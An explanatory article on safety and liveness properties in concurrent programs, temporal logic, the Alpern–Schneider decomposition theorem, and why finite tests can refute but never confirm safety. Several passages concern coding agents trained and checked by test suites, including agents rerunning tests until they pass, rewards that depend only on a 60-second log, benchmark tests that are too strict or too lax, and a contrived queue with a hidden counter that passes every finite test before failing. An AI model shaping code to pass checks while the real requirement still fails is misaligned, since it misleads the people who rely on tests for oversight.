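# Safety and liveness properties, and what finite tests can show about them

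## What are executions, properties and tests?

Safety and liveness are two kinds of requirement on how a program behaves while it runs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that two trains are never on the same stretch of track at once. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a train waiting at a red signal getting a green one. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, in a paper on proving programs correct when several processes run at once. In 1985, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave liveness the formal definition that the field still uses.

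The distinction matters for testing because every test ends. A tester who has watched a program for a minute has seen one minute of one run, and what that minute can show depends on the kind of requirement being tested. This matters more now that programmers hand whole projects to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench*, a benchmark for such agents, that the agents produce more code than any developer can review, so oversight is reduced to the automated test suite.

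### Programs as sequences of states

In *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025), Lamport calls a program traditional if it takes input, produces output and stops. Almost all programs were like this when he was a student. A table of inputs and outputs often describes such a program well enough, but it does not describe web servers or operating systems, which are meant to keep running and have parts that act at the same time. In *A Formal Basis for the Specification of Concurrent Systems*, Lamport says that concurrent programs of this kind need to be described by their behaviour over time.

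A *state* is a snapshot of the program at one moment, giving the value of every variable and the point each process has reached in its code. An *execution* is one run of the program, written as an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) require each state after s₀ to result from a single atomic action in the state before it, meaning an action that no other process can interrupt. The model therefore puts actions in a single sequence even when processes run side by side, and it represents the unpredictability of concurrency as different possible orders of those actions.

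When a run ends, Alpern and Schneider repeat its final state forever, so one definition covers both a script that halts after a second and a server that runs for years. The sequence gives the order of the states but not their timing, so any statement about seconds requires a clock reading among the variables.

A *prefix* is the first *n* states of an execution, for some finite *n* (Alpern and Schneider call it a "partial execution"). Nobody observes more than a prefix, because an execution is modeled as an infinite sequence of states and any log of it is finite.

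### A job queue

Suppose that a coding agent has written a job queue. Users submit jobs, such as resizing an image or sending an invoice, and four workers carry them out. A worker takes a waiting job and holds it while working on it. It then either marks the job as finished or, if something goes wrong, puts it back on the queue for another attempt. The people who ordered the queue have two requirements:

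- Requirement S: no two workers ever hold the same job at once. (Otherwise a customer may get two invoices.)
- Requirement L: every submitted job eventually finishes.

Here is the beginning of one execution, with two jobs, A and B, that users have already submitted.

| State | Last action | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | none yet | waiting | waiting |
| s₁ | worker 1 takes A | with worker 1 | waiting |
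| s₂ | worker 2 takes B | with worker 1 | with worker 2 |
| s₃ | worker 1 finishes A | finished | with worker 2 |
| s₄ | worker 2 puts B back | finished | waiting |

These five states are a prefix that very different executions share. Worker 3 may take job B next and finish it, after which the last state repeats forever. Worker 2 may instead take B again, fail, put it back, and repeat this forever. Or workers 1 and 3 may both take B in the next two steps. Which of these continuations are possible depends on the agent's code, and we can't tell from the five rows alone.

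### Properties as sets of executions

Alpern and Schneider define a *property* as a set of executions, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. Requirement S corresponds to the set of all executions in which every state has at most one holder for each job. Requirement L corresponds to the set of all executions in which every submitted job later reaches the state "finished". Of the three continuations above, the one in which worker 3 finishes B is in both sets. The endless retrying is in S's set but not in L's. The double take is not in S's set, whatever happens to job B afterwards.

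A program also determines a set of executions, E, which contains every execution it can produce, over all inputs and all orders of events. The program *has* a property P if every execution in E is also in P, written E ⊆ P.

This is a strict standard. A queue that hands a job to two workers once in a billion runs does not have property S, even though most of its users would never notice. A team might reasonably ask only that double takes happen in fewer than one run in a million. That requirement concerns frequencies across many runs, so it can't be checked against a single execution and is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. S and L do qualify, because each run meets or breaks them by itself, and both are close to stock examples in their paper. S is a form of mutual exclusion, under which two processes never execute their critical sections (stretches of code that only one process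 may be in) at the same time. L is what Alpern and Schneider call guaranteed service, under which every request for service is eventually satisfied.

### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Requirements like these lean on a few small words about time, and English uses those words loosely. Temporal logic gives them fixed meanings. Arthur Prior, a philosopher, developed it in the late 1950s to reason about tense, and in 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using it to verify programs. Three of its operators are enough here, where p and q stand for conditions that are true or false in a given state:

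- *Always* p, written □p, holds if p is true now and in every later state.
- *Eventually* p, written ◇p, holds if p is true now or in at least one later state.
- p *until* q, written p U q, holds if q is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that.

Requirement S then reads "always, no job has two holders". Requirement L needs two operators, one inside the other. For each job, it is □(submitted → ◇finished), or "always, if the job is in the queue, then eventually it is finished". Without the outer "always", the formula would cover only the jobs that are in the queue in the first state, and not a job that a user submits an hour later.

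Two of these meanings differ from ordinary usage. "Eventually" sets no time limit, so a job that finishes after a thousand years still satisfies L. In temporal logic, "until" requires the awaited event to happen, so "the job waits until a worker takes it" is false of an execution in which the job waits for ever. In ordinary English, "the shop will stay open until the owner finds a buyer" can be true even if no buyer ever turns up.

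"Always" and "eventually" can also be defined in terms of each other. When each execution is a single sequence of states, "eventually p" means the same as "not always not p". For example, denying that a job will ever finish is the same as claiming that it stays unfinished in every state from now on. The operators can be combined, so □◇p means that p is true infinitely often, and ◇□p means that from some point on p stays true forever.

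### What a test covers

*Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering from the IEEE Computer Society, defines testing as checking a program's behaviour on a finite set of cases, which testers select from a usually infinite domain. Testing also needs an *oracle*, which SWEBOK defines as any person or mechanism that decides whether the program behaved correctly and gives the verdict "pass" or "fail".

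"Finite" in that definition refers to the number of cases, but each case is also finite in length, because the tester has to stop observing at some point. Both limits matter for safety and liveness, so a *test* is best understood as a run on a chosen input for a finite time, followed by a verdict on the prefix that the tester observed.

A short script tests the job queue. It submits 100 jobs to the four workers, records events for 60 seconds, and then checks the log to see whether any two workers held the same job at the same time and whether all 100 jobs finished. We assume that the log is complete and accurate, so the check would catch any case of two workers holding the same job within the 60 seconds. There are still two things the script does not observe.

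One thing a test log leaves out is the rest of the run. In production the queue will run for months. A counter may overflow after two billion jobs, or a small memory leak may use up the machine's memory within days, and a log that stops after a minute will show neither. If a program halts and the tester sees it stop, the tester knows the rest of that execution, because it only repeats the final state. A queue that is supposed to keep serving its users isn't meant to halt, so the tester can't fill in the rest of its run this way.

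The other is every run that did not happen. Some of those runs have different inputs, such as 101 jobs, or a job whose file is missing. Others have the same input but a different *schedule*, the order in which the operating system and the hardware let the workers act. SWEBOK notes that a complex, nondeterministic system may react to the same input in different ways, so the input value alone is not always enough to specify a test.

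As an example of how schedules matter, suppose that the agent's code takes a job in two atomic steps. A worker first reads the job's "holder" field. If the field was empty, the worker then writes its own number there and starts the job. Now suppose workers 1 and 2 both try to take the same job. Each must read before it writes, so the four steps have six possible orders. In two of them, one worker reads and writes before the other begins, so only one starts the job. In the other four, both workers read the empty field before either writes to it, so both start the job and requirement S fails.

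The test will not necessarily catch the fault two times in three. If the read and the write are a microsecond apart, both workers have to arrive within about a microsecond of each other, and in 100 jobs this may never happen. The tester can't try every order either. If each of the four workers handles 25 jobs with two steps per job, the 200 steps can be interleaved in 200!/(50!)⁴ ways, or about 10¹¹⁷.

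Reducing one of the gaps does not reduce the other. A tester would learn nothing about the schedules that did not come up by leaving a single run going for a year, and even testing every input and schedule for 60 seconds, if that were possible, would not show what happens after that.

### Agents that rerun tests until they pass

Coding agents are trained using tests and also run tests when they work. In reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, the agent attempts a programming task, and the trainer runs a set of tests on its final patch (its edits to the code). Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the standard recipe, in which the reward is 1 if the patch passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. If oₜ is 1 when test t passes and 0 when it fails, the reward is the product o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ, so a patch that passes 49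 tests out of 50 gets the same reward as one that passes none. *SWE-World* (2026) uses the same rule. Rewards can also come from other sources. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a separate model to grade an agent's work without running any tests, though they too describe feedback from unit tests as widely used. After training, agents run tests themselves. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex coding agent, to run tests repeatedly until they pass. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its agent Claude Code recommends giving the agent a check that returns pass or fail, so that it can read the result and keep trying until the check passes. Users can also install a script that blocks the agent from ending its turn while the check fails, although the software overrides the block after eight refusals in a row.

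In the job queue example, the agent writes the code and runs the 60-second script. If the log shows that workers 2 and 4 both held job 37, the agent changes the code that takes jobs and reruns the script, stopping the first time it passes. If a trainer bases the reward on the same script, the reward depends entirely on what reaches the log in those 60 seconds. Two versions of the queue that produce equally clean logs receive the same reward, even if one would lose a job in the second minute.

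## What separates a safety property from a liveness property?

Lamport's distinction goes back to Robert Floyd, who in 1967 published a method for proving two things about a program with a single process. *Partial correctness* means that if the program starts with acceptable input, it can stop only with a correct answer, and *termination* means that it does stop. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to terminate, so he had to generalise both ideas. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defined a safety property as one stating that something will not happen, and a liveness property as one stating that something must happen. Lamport took the two names from Petri nets, a notation for modelling concurrent systems, where they have different technical meanings.

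Lamport's first example was a buffer with room for a fixed number of messages. A producer adds messages and a consumer takes them out. He proved that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. His proof could allow executions in which only one of the two processes ever runs. He noted that such executions don't affect safety, but a proof of liveness has to exclude them.

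These one-line definitions are enough for clear cases like the buffer, but they help less with a requirement such as "no job will wait for ever", which both forbids something and requires something.

### Lamport's 1984 definition of safety

Lamport gave a precise definition of safety in 1984. It uses frozen versions of an execution, each made by cutting the execution off after some state and repeating that state forever. A property P is a safety property if an execution is in P exactly when all of its frozen versions are in P.

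Requirement S, that no two workers ever hold the same job at once, meets this condition. If no job ever has two holders in an execution, the same is true of every frozen version of it. If some job has two holders at state s₄₀, the version frozen at s₄₀ also breaks the requirement. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives an example that does not meet the condition, the formula "eventually x = 3". An execution in which x first becomes 3 in the tenth state satisfies the formula, but in the version frozen at the fifth state, x never becomes 3.

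Lamport's condition fails, however, for some requirements that look like safety properties. In *Safety without Stuttering*, Alpern, Demers and Schneider (1985) considered the requirement that a clock variable increase at every step. This looks like a safety property because the bad thing is a step at which the clock fails to advance. But the clock has stopped in every frozen execution, so even an execution with a perfect clock has frozen versions that break the requirement.

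The difficulty affects only properties that depend on whether a state repeats. Lamport had argued that such properties are of no real interest in program verification, and Alpern and colleagues agreed. But they called this a religious issue and wrote that a formalization of safety "should serve many faiths".

### Alpern and Schneider's definitions

Alpern and Schneider's 1985 definition of safety allows any continuation after the cut, where Lamport's allows only a frozen one. Write Σ for the set of all states, Σ* for the set of finite sequences of states and Σ^ω for the set of infinite ones. For an execution σ, let σᵢ be the prefix consisting of its first i states, and let σᵢβ be that prefix followed by the infinite sequence β. The definitions are then:

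- P is a safety property if ∀σ ∈ Σ^ω: σ ∉ P ⇒ (∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ Σ^ω: σᵢβ ∉ P).
- P is a liveness property if ∀α ∈ Σ*: ∃β ∈ Σ^ω: αβ ∈ P.

P is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a *bad prefix*, a prefix after which P is violated whatever follows. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to an execution that satisfies P.

The bad thing has to be irremediable because a safety property forbids it from ever happening. Suppose a shop's rule is "no customer is ever charged twice for one order". A second charge breaks this rule, even if the shop refunds it the next day. If the rule is instead "every double charge is eventually refunded", a double charge doesn't break it. The shop can still give the refund at any later time, so this second rule is a liveness property.

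The number i in the definition of safety means that the bad thing happens at an identifiable point. Lamport explains that a violating execution has a shortest prefix that violates the property, and the last step of that prefix is the one that causes the violation. In the job queue, it is the step in which a second worker takes a job that another worker already holds. Recognizing the violation may require looking at earlier steps too. *Defining Safety and Liveness*, an online note on the 1985 paper, gives the example "if x = 0 then x = 1 three steps later", which can't be checked by looking at one state.

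The good thing that a liveness property requires can happen at a single step, as termination does when a program reaches its final instruction. But *starvation freedom* requires a process to make progress infinitely often, which no single step can complete. A process that has made progress a million times may still wait forever afterwards. Alpern and Schneider describe the good thing in starvation freedom as an infinite collection of events.

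The continuation β in the definition of liveness can be any sequence of states, including one that the program could never produce. Suppose a bug in the job queue deletes the record of job B, so the program will never finish job B. Requirement L, that every submitted job eventually finishes, is still a liveness property, because there is a sequence of states in which B reappears and then finishes. The definitions classify requirements without reference to any program. Lamport points out that someone who knows the program can often tell, without looking at an execution, that the good thing will not happen.

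For properties that ignore repeated states, Alpern and colleagues proved that the 1984 and 1985 definitions of safety agree. Suppose first that P meets Lamport's condition and that every prefix of σ has a continuation in P. By Lamport's condition, each continuation's frozen versions are also in P, and one of them is σ frozen at the end of that prefix. All of σ's frozen versions are therefore in P, so σ is too, again by Lamport's condition. An execution outside P must therefore have a prefix with no continuation in P, as the 1985 definition requires.

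For the other direction, suppose that P meets the 1985 definition and that σ is in P. Repeating one state of σ any finite number of times before going on gives another execution in P, because P ignores repetition. Every prefix of a frozen version of σ therefore has a continuation in P, so the frozen version has no bad prefix and is in P. Conversely, if all the frozen versions of σ are in P, every prefix of σ has a continuation in P, so σ is in P.

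### Ordinary requirements, classified

The first seven requirements in this table are examples that Alpern and Schneider classify themselves. The last two follow from their definitions.

| Requirement | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Safety | Two processes are in their critical sections at once, and no later state undoes this. |
| Deadlock freedom | Safety | The bad thing is a state in which processes wait for each other and none can move. |
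| Partial correctness | Safety | The program stops with a wrong answer. |
| First-come-first-served | Safety | The program serves a request while an earlier one is still waiting. |
| Termination | Liveness | However long the program has run, it may still reach its final instruction. |
| Starvation freedom | Liveness | However long a process has waited, it may still make progress, and then do so again and again. |
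| "Every request is answered" | Liveness | An answer may still come for any request that is open. |
| "Never writes outside its directory" | Safety | The bad thing is one write to a path outside the directory. Deleting the file afterwards does not undo the write. |
| "Answers within 200 ms" | Safety | The clock passes 200 ms and the request still has no answer. |

Deadlock freedom is a safety property, but it is easy to mistake for a liveness property because it sounds like a demand for progress. A deadlock is visible in a single state, whereas a process can starve while all the others keep working, and no state marks the point at which its wait became endless.

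The 200 ms requirement is a *deadline property*, which means the good thing must happen within a fixed time. Without the time limit, the requirement becomes "every request is answered" and changes from a safety property to a liveness property.

A program that does nothing satisfies mutual exclusion, partial correctness, first-come-first-served and the directory rule. Lamport says the same of most safety properties, and gives this as a practical reason to check liveness also. The 200 ms requirement is an exception, because an idle program violates it once a request has waited too long.

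### "Never" and "for all inputs"

Any requirement of the form "never p", where p is a condition on states, is a safety property. If an execution violates it, p is true in some state of that execution. The prefix that ends with the first such state is bad, because every continuation of it contains that state and therefore violates "never p". The same argument works when the forbidden thing is a step, such as a write to a file, or a pattern spread over several states, as in first-come-first-served. The argument requires only that some finite part of the execution contain the whole forbidden thing.

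Conversely, any safety property can be restated as "the execution never produces one of these bad prefixes". If recognising the bad thing takes several states, a programmer can add a variable that records the relevant history. For first-come-first-served, the variable would list the waiting requests in order of arrival and record whether the program has ever served one out of turn. The requirement then becomes a condition on single states, so a proof of safety can use an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

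However, a requirement that contains the word "never" is not always a safety property. "A job never waits for ever" restates requirement L, and it is a liveness property because no finite prefix can contain the endless wait it forbids.

The first words of a requirement such as "for all inputs" do not help classify it either. For a function that sorts lists, "for every list, the function returns only a correctly sorted list" requires partial correctness of each run, which is a safety property, while "for every list, the function returns" requires termination, which is a liveness property. Each execution has only one input, so "for every list" is not part of the property that a single execution satisfies. It comes from the definition of a program having a property, E ⊆ P, which requires every execution of the program to satisfy the property. "Under every schedule" comes from the same definition.

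### Splitting any property into safety and liveness

Many requirements, such as "every order produces exactly one invoice", are neither safety nor liveness properties. A second invoice for the same order would violate this requirement irreversibly, so the requirement isn't a liveness property. An order that waits forever for its invoice also violates it, but without any bad prefix, so it isn't a safety property either. The requirement splits easily into a safety property, "no order ever produces two invoices", and a liveness property, "every order eventually produces an invoice".

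Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way. They used Gordon Plotkin's proposal to read the two definitions in terms of topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness. Here, two executions are close if they agree for a long time from the start. All the executions that begin with a given prefix form a *basic open set*, and an *open set* is any union of basic open sets. If an execution is in an open set, some finite prefix of it is enough to show this, because every execution that begins with that prefix is also in the set.

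A *closed set* is the complement of an open set within the set of all executions. Every execution outside a closed set has a finite prefix whose continuations are all outside the set too. Safety properties are defined by this same condition, so they are exactly the closed sets.

A *dense set* has at least one member in every nonempty open set. The fractions are dense among the real numbers because every interval, however short, contains a fraction. For executions, density means that every finite prefix has a continuation in the set, so the liveness properties are the dense sets.

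The theorem states that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof constructs both. The safety property, Safe(P), is the set of executions whose every prefix can be extended to an execution in P. The liveness property, Live(P), contains every execution except those that are in Safe(P) but not in P.

1. P is contained in Safe(P). If σ is in P, every prefix of σ has a continuation in P, namely the rest of σ.
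2. Safe(P) is a safety property. If σ is not in Safe(P), some prefix of σ has no continuation in P. Any other execution with that prefix is outside Safe(P) for the same reason, so the prefix is bad for Safe(P).
3. Live(P) is a liveness property. Take any prefix α. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in Live(P), because Live(P) leaves out nothing that is in P. If α has no continuation in P, then no execution beginning with α is in Safe(P), and Live(P) contains all of them. Either way, α has a continuation in Live(P).
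4. The intersection is P. Of the executions in Safe(P), Live(P) leaves out exactly those that are not in P.

Alpern and Schneider's proof of the third step is topological. If Live(P) were not dense, it would be disjoint from some nonempty open set, and removing that set from Safe(P) would leave a smaller closed set that still contained P. This is impossible because Safe(P) is the smallest closed set that contains P. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor proved the theorem differently in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) and checked their proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

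*Defining Safety and Liveness* illustrates the construction with the property P, "x is 0 at first, and eventually x is 1". Any prefix that starts with x = 0 can be continued so that x becomes 1, so Safe(P) contains every execution that starts with x = 0. This includes the execution in which x stays 0 for ever, which isn't in P, although no finite prefix of it shows that. Live(P) excludes this execution and all others in which x starts at 0 and never becomes 1.

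Safe(P) also has the same bad prefixes as P. Any prefix with a continuation in P has one in Safe(P), by the first step of the proof, and the converse follows from the definition of Safe(P). Every violation of P that can be detected from a finite prefix therefore also violates Safe(P), so Live(P) only has to exclude the violations that can't be detected from any finite prefix.

### "Until" and total correctness

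In the requirement "the job waits until a worker takes it", "until" means, as in temporal logic, that a worker does eventually take the job. An execution can break this requirement in two ways. The job may stop waiting before any worker has taken it, for example because its record disappears, or it may wait forever.

A finite prefix can show that the record has vanished, so Safe(P) excludes executions in which the job stops waiting too early. It keeps those in which the job waits forever, which Live(P) excludes. Alpern and Schneider choose a simpler liveness property for "until", which in this example would be "a worker eventually takes the job". This is stricter than Live(P) because it also excludes executions in which the record disappears and no worker ever takes the job. Safe(P) already excludes those, so intersecting either liveness property with Safe(P) gives P. More than one liveness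 property can therefore be combined with Safe(P) to give P, and Live(P) is the most permissive of them.

*Total correctness* means that a program started with acceptable input stops with a correct answer. It is the intersection of partial correctness and termination, the two properties that Floyd's method dealt with. A useful sorting function needs both. A function that loops forever is partially correct because it never returns a wrong answer, and a function that immediately returns an empty list for every input satisfies termination.

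Distinguishing safety from liveness helps people prove programs correct because the two classes need different proof methods, which is the reason Alpern and Schneider give for the distinction. Proving partial correctness, a safety property, requires an invariant, and proving termination, a liveness property, requires a ranking function, which is a measure that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever.

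### Limits of the classification

A second theorem in the same paper states that if there are at least two possible states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. This makes it harder to see safety and liveness as independent ingredients of a property, as the first theorem might suggest. For two states a and b, let Lₐ be the set of executions that eventually repeat a forever, and L_b the set of those that eventually repeat b forever. Both are liveness properties, since any prefix can be followed by an endless run of a's or of b's, and they have no execution in common.

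Now add the executions in P to each of them. P ∪ Lₐ and P ∪ L_b are still liveness properties, because adding executions to a set can't take away a continuation that a prefix already had. Their intersection is

(P ∪ Lₐ) ∩ (P ∪ L_b) = P ∪ (Lₐ ∩ L_b) = P.

This works even when P is requirement S, mutual exclusion for jobs. S is the intersection of "S holds, or the run ends with *a* repeated forever" and "S holds, or the run ends with *b* repeated forever". Nobody would write a specification like that, but the example shows that a requirement built entirely from liveness properties can be a safety property, so one has to classify the combination separately from its parts.

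The set of all executions is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property, and every program satisfies it because it excludes no execution. If another property P were both, some execution σ would be outside P. Because P is a safety property, σ would have a finite prefix with no continuation in P. But because P is also a liveness property, that prefix would have a continuation in P, which is a contradiction.

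The intersection and union of two safety properties are both safety properties. The union of two liveness properties is also a liveness property, but their intersection need not be. For example, "the lamp eventually stays on for good" and "the lamp eventually stays off for good" are both liveness properties, but no execution satisfies both, so every prefix is bad for their intersection. Alpern and Schneider report in a footnote that Plotkin was unhappy with their definition of liveness for this reason.

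They kept the definition anyway. They argue that a looser one would admit some property with a prefix that no continuation can rescue. Such a prefix is a bad thing, so the property would be at least partly a safety property. They also give counterexamples to stricter definitions. For example, *absolute liveness* requires that any execution satisfying the property still satisfy it when placed after any prefix. This would exclude "every request is answered", because an execution without requests satisfies that property but fails it when placed after a prefix with an unanswered request.

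*Uniform liveness* is less demanding and requires only a single continuation that works after every prefix. It would exclude a rule such as "if the server starts in debug mode, logging eventually stays on for good, and otherwise it eventually stays off for good", because no single continuation works after both kinds of start. Yet the rule clearly requires something good to happen eventually. Neither of these stricter definitions would have answered Plotkin's objection, because the sets Lₐ and L_b satisfy both definitions and their intersection is still empty.

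Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definition was right, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined concepts. They believed that any stricter definition would put undue limits on what can count as a good thing, but admitted that they couldn't prove this either. The informal ideas of safety and liveness had turned out to match closed sets and dense sets in topology, and they took this as a sign that the definitions capture a fundamental distinction.

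## Why can a finite test refute a safety property but not confirm it?

Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, and a bad prefix is finite, so a tester can observe all of it. Suppose the 60-second script for the job queue records that worker 4 took job 37 while worker 2 still held it. Call the prefix that ends with this step α. The tester can now reason as follows:

1. The program has just produced α, so α is the start of some execution σ in E, the set of the program's executions.
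2. Every continuation of α breaks requirement S. So σ breaks it too, whatever happened after the tester stopped watching.
3. As Alpern and Schneider define it, a program has a property only if all its executions do. Since σ does not have S, neither does the program.

This argument doesn't depend on other runs. The program lacks S even if the script passed 999 times before the failure and passes another 999 times after it. Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and they often rerun a flaky test until it passes. A later pass does not cancel a failure that showed a real double take.

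A clean log can't confirm the property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, study a version of temporal logic that gives a finite prefix the verdict "false" if no continuation satisfies the formula, "true" if every continuation does, and "?" otherwise. The log with the double take gets "false", and a longer recording of the same run can't change that. A clean log gets "?", however long it is, because a double take may still follow.

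### When a failed test is wrong

The argument above assumes that the log is accurate and that the test checks the right requirement. Either assumption can fail.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, illustrates the limits of observation with a system that emits the signal p at every step. At one step, an error may occur that the observer cannot see, and the system continues to emit p. Runs with and without the error look the same forever, so a longer test does not help detect it. In a variant, the system switches to a different signal, r, at some point after the error. An observer who sees r knows that the error happened, but the delay has no upper limit, so a test of fixed length may end before r appears.

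The job queue would have the same problem if its log recorded only finished jobs. Two workers could both take an invoice job and both send the invoice, and the log would show one finished job. Bad records can also show a violation that never happened. Suppose worker 1 gives up a job at 10.000 seconds and worker 2 takes it at 10.002. If worker 2's clock runs 5 milliseconds slow, the log will show worker 2 taking the job at 9.997, while worker 1 still held it.

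SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public Python projects, had many mistakes about the requirement itself. A model gets a bug report and the code from before a human fixed the bug. The model's edit must pass tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, as well as regression tests, which check that the rest of the code still works. The model is not shown any of these tests.

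In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description did not specify. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

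One problem whose tests are too strict comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The bug report asks for a diagram tool to read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human programmer chose and that isn't in the report. A solution that reads type hints correctly but uses another name fails with an import error before any test checks its behavior. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the human fix dealt with three separate bugs. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

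In the Pylint case, the failed test refutes the claim that the edited code contains a function called `get_annotation`, but nobody had asked for a function of that name. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, it had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests. Some faulty problems still got through.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which can help the models pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly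 ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of these faults are the opposite of the Pylint fault. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers most often complained that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

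### A faulty queue for any finite set of tests

Even if the log is complete and the tests check exactly requirement S, passing them does not show that the queue has S. We can prove this by building a queue that passes the tests but violates S.

Every test ends, so for any finite set of tests there is a number N such that none runs for more than N steps. Suppose we add a hidden counter to a queue that satisfies requirement S, and the counter goes up by one at every step. The modified queue behaves exactly like the original through step N, but at step N + 1 it records workers 1 and 2 as joint holders of the first job.

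Any log that the tests can produce from the modified queue could also have come from the original. A test's verdict depends only on the log, so the modified queue passes whenever the original does, and one step later it breaks S. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the same argument to show that no finite set of tests is complete, where a complete set is one that only correct implementations pass. If the longest test has N inputs, an implementation may follow its specification for N inputs and then depart from it.

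A faulty queue can pass every test even if its fault would appear immediately on an untested input. The tests use finitely many inputs, and a job queue has no fixed limit on what users may submit, so some inputs remain untested. If the largest test submits 100 jobs, a programmer could add a rule that lets a second worker take the first job straight away, but only when there are 101 jobs.

A tester who learns of the hidden counter can add a test of N + 1 steps, which that queue will fail. But another faulty queue, whose counter runs one step further, will pass the longer set of tests. Every finite set of tests has some faulty queue that passes it, but no faulty queue passes every possible test. Any queue that lacks S has an execution with a bad prefix, and a test with the right input, the right schedule and enough steps will reach it. If a tester could work through all inputs, schedules and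 lengths in turn, every faulty queue would eventually fail. With a correct queue, the tester would go on forever, and the results would never show that the queue was correct.

Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect as this contrived design. The earlier queue, whose workers read a job's "holder" field in one step and write to it in the next, has no counter and no special rule for 101 jobs, and its programmer may have believed it was correct. If no two workers collide during the test, its log looks the same as the log of a queue with a proper lock.

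The objection does show that a tester who feels sure the queue has no hidden counter must be relying on evidence other than the test results, such as having read the code or knowing who wrote it.

### Dijkstra and Popper

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known statement of this limit in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he wrote that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". People usually quote the line alone, but Dijkstra presents it as a corollary of an argument about a piece of hardware.

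Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would therefore perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime. Yet its users needed every multiplication to be right, because nobody could know in advance which ones a program would use. Programmers think about "the product" of two numbers without considering particular values, which works only if the circuit is correct for all values.

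Testers could try a sample, but Dijkstra warned that it might miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that there was no convincing way to demonstrate correctness as long as the tester treated the circuit as a *black box*, known only by its inputs and outputs. In a related lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he described studying a mechanism's structure instead, until one could say that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. For software, he hoped that such reasoning might eventually reduce the number of necessary tests to zero. His remark is therefore about testing without knowledge of the program's structure. The faulty queues above support this reading, since anyone who read their code would see the hidden counter.

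The philosopher Karl Popper had described the same asymmetry in science in 1934. In *A survey of some fundamental problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he attributes it to the logical form of universal statements, such as "all swans are white". No number of statements about single cases implies a universal statement, but one such statement can contradict it. By *modus tollens*, if the law implies that this swan is white, and it is not, then the law is false.

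The statement "the queue has requirement S" covers every state of every execution. A test log contains finitely many states from one execution, so it can contradict the statement but never imply it.

Popper also considered the objection that a scientist can always escape a refutation by adding an auxiliary hypothesis, changing a definition, or refusing to accept the observation. A programmer faced with the double take of job 37 can likewise blame the clocks, decide that a worker doesn't "hold" a job until it has started on it, or close the bug report. Popper admitted that logic alone cannot rule out these escapes, and proposed a method of science that excludes them. A tester can't exclude them entirely, because sometimes the clock was slow, and the programmer who failed the Pylint test had in fact fixed the bug. But a tester can insist on separate evidence that the clock was slow before setting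 the failure aside.

The comparison is imperfect because programmers can read the program, whereas physicists cannot read the laws of nature and can only test conjectures about them. Programmers sometimes also know that the number of cases is finite.

### Testing every input

The simplest way around Dijkstra's remark is to test every input. Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that this proves a function correct if its set of inputs is finite. Faster hardware has made this feasible even for Dijkstra's own example. At a billion multiplications a second, 2⁵⁴ multiplications take about 208 days, or five hours if split across a thousand processors.

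A function that takes one 32-bit integer has 2³² possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. At a million tests per second, testing them all takes about 72 minutes. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has only four times as many bits of input, but it has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines, each running a billion tests per second, would need roughly 10¹³ years to test them all, several hundred times the age of the universe.

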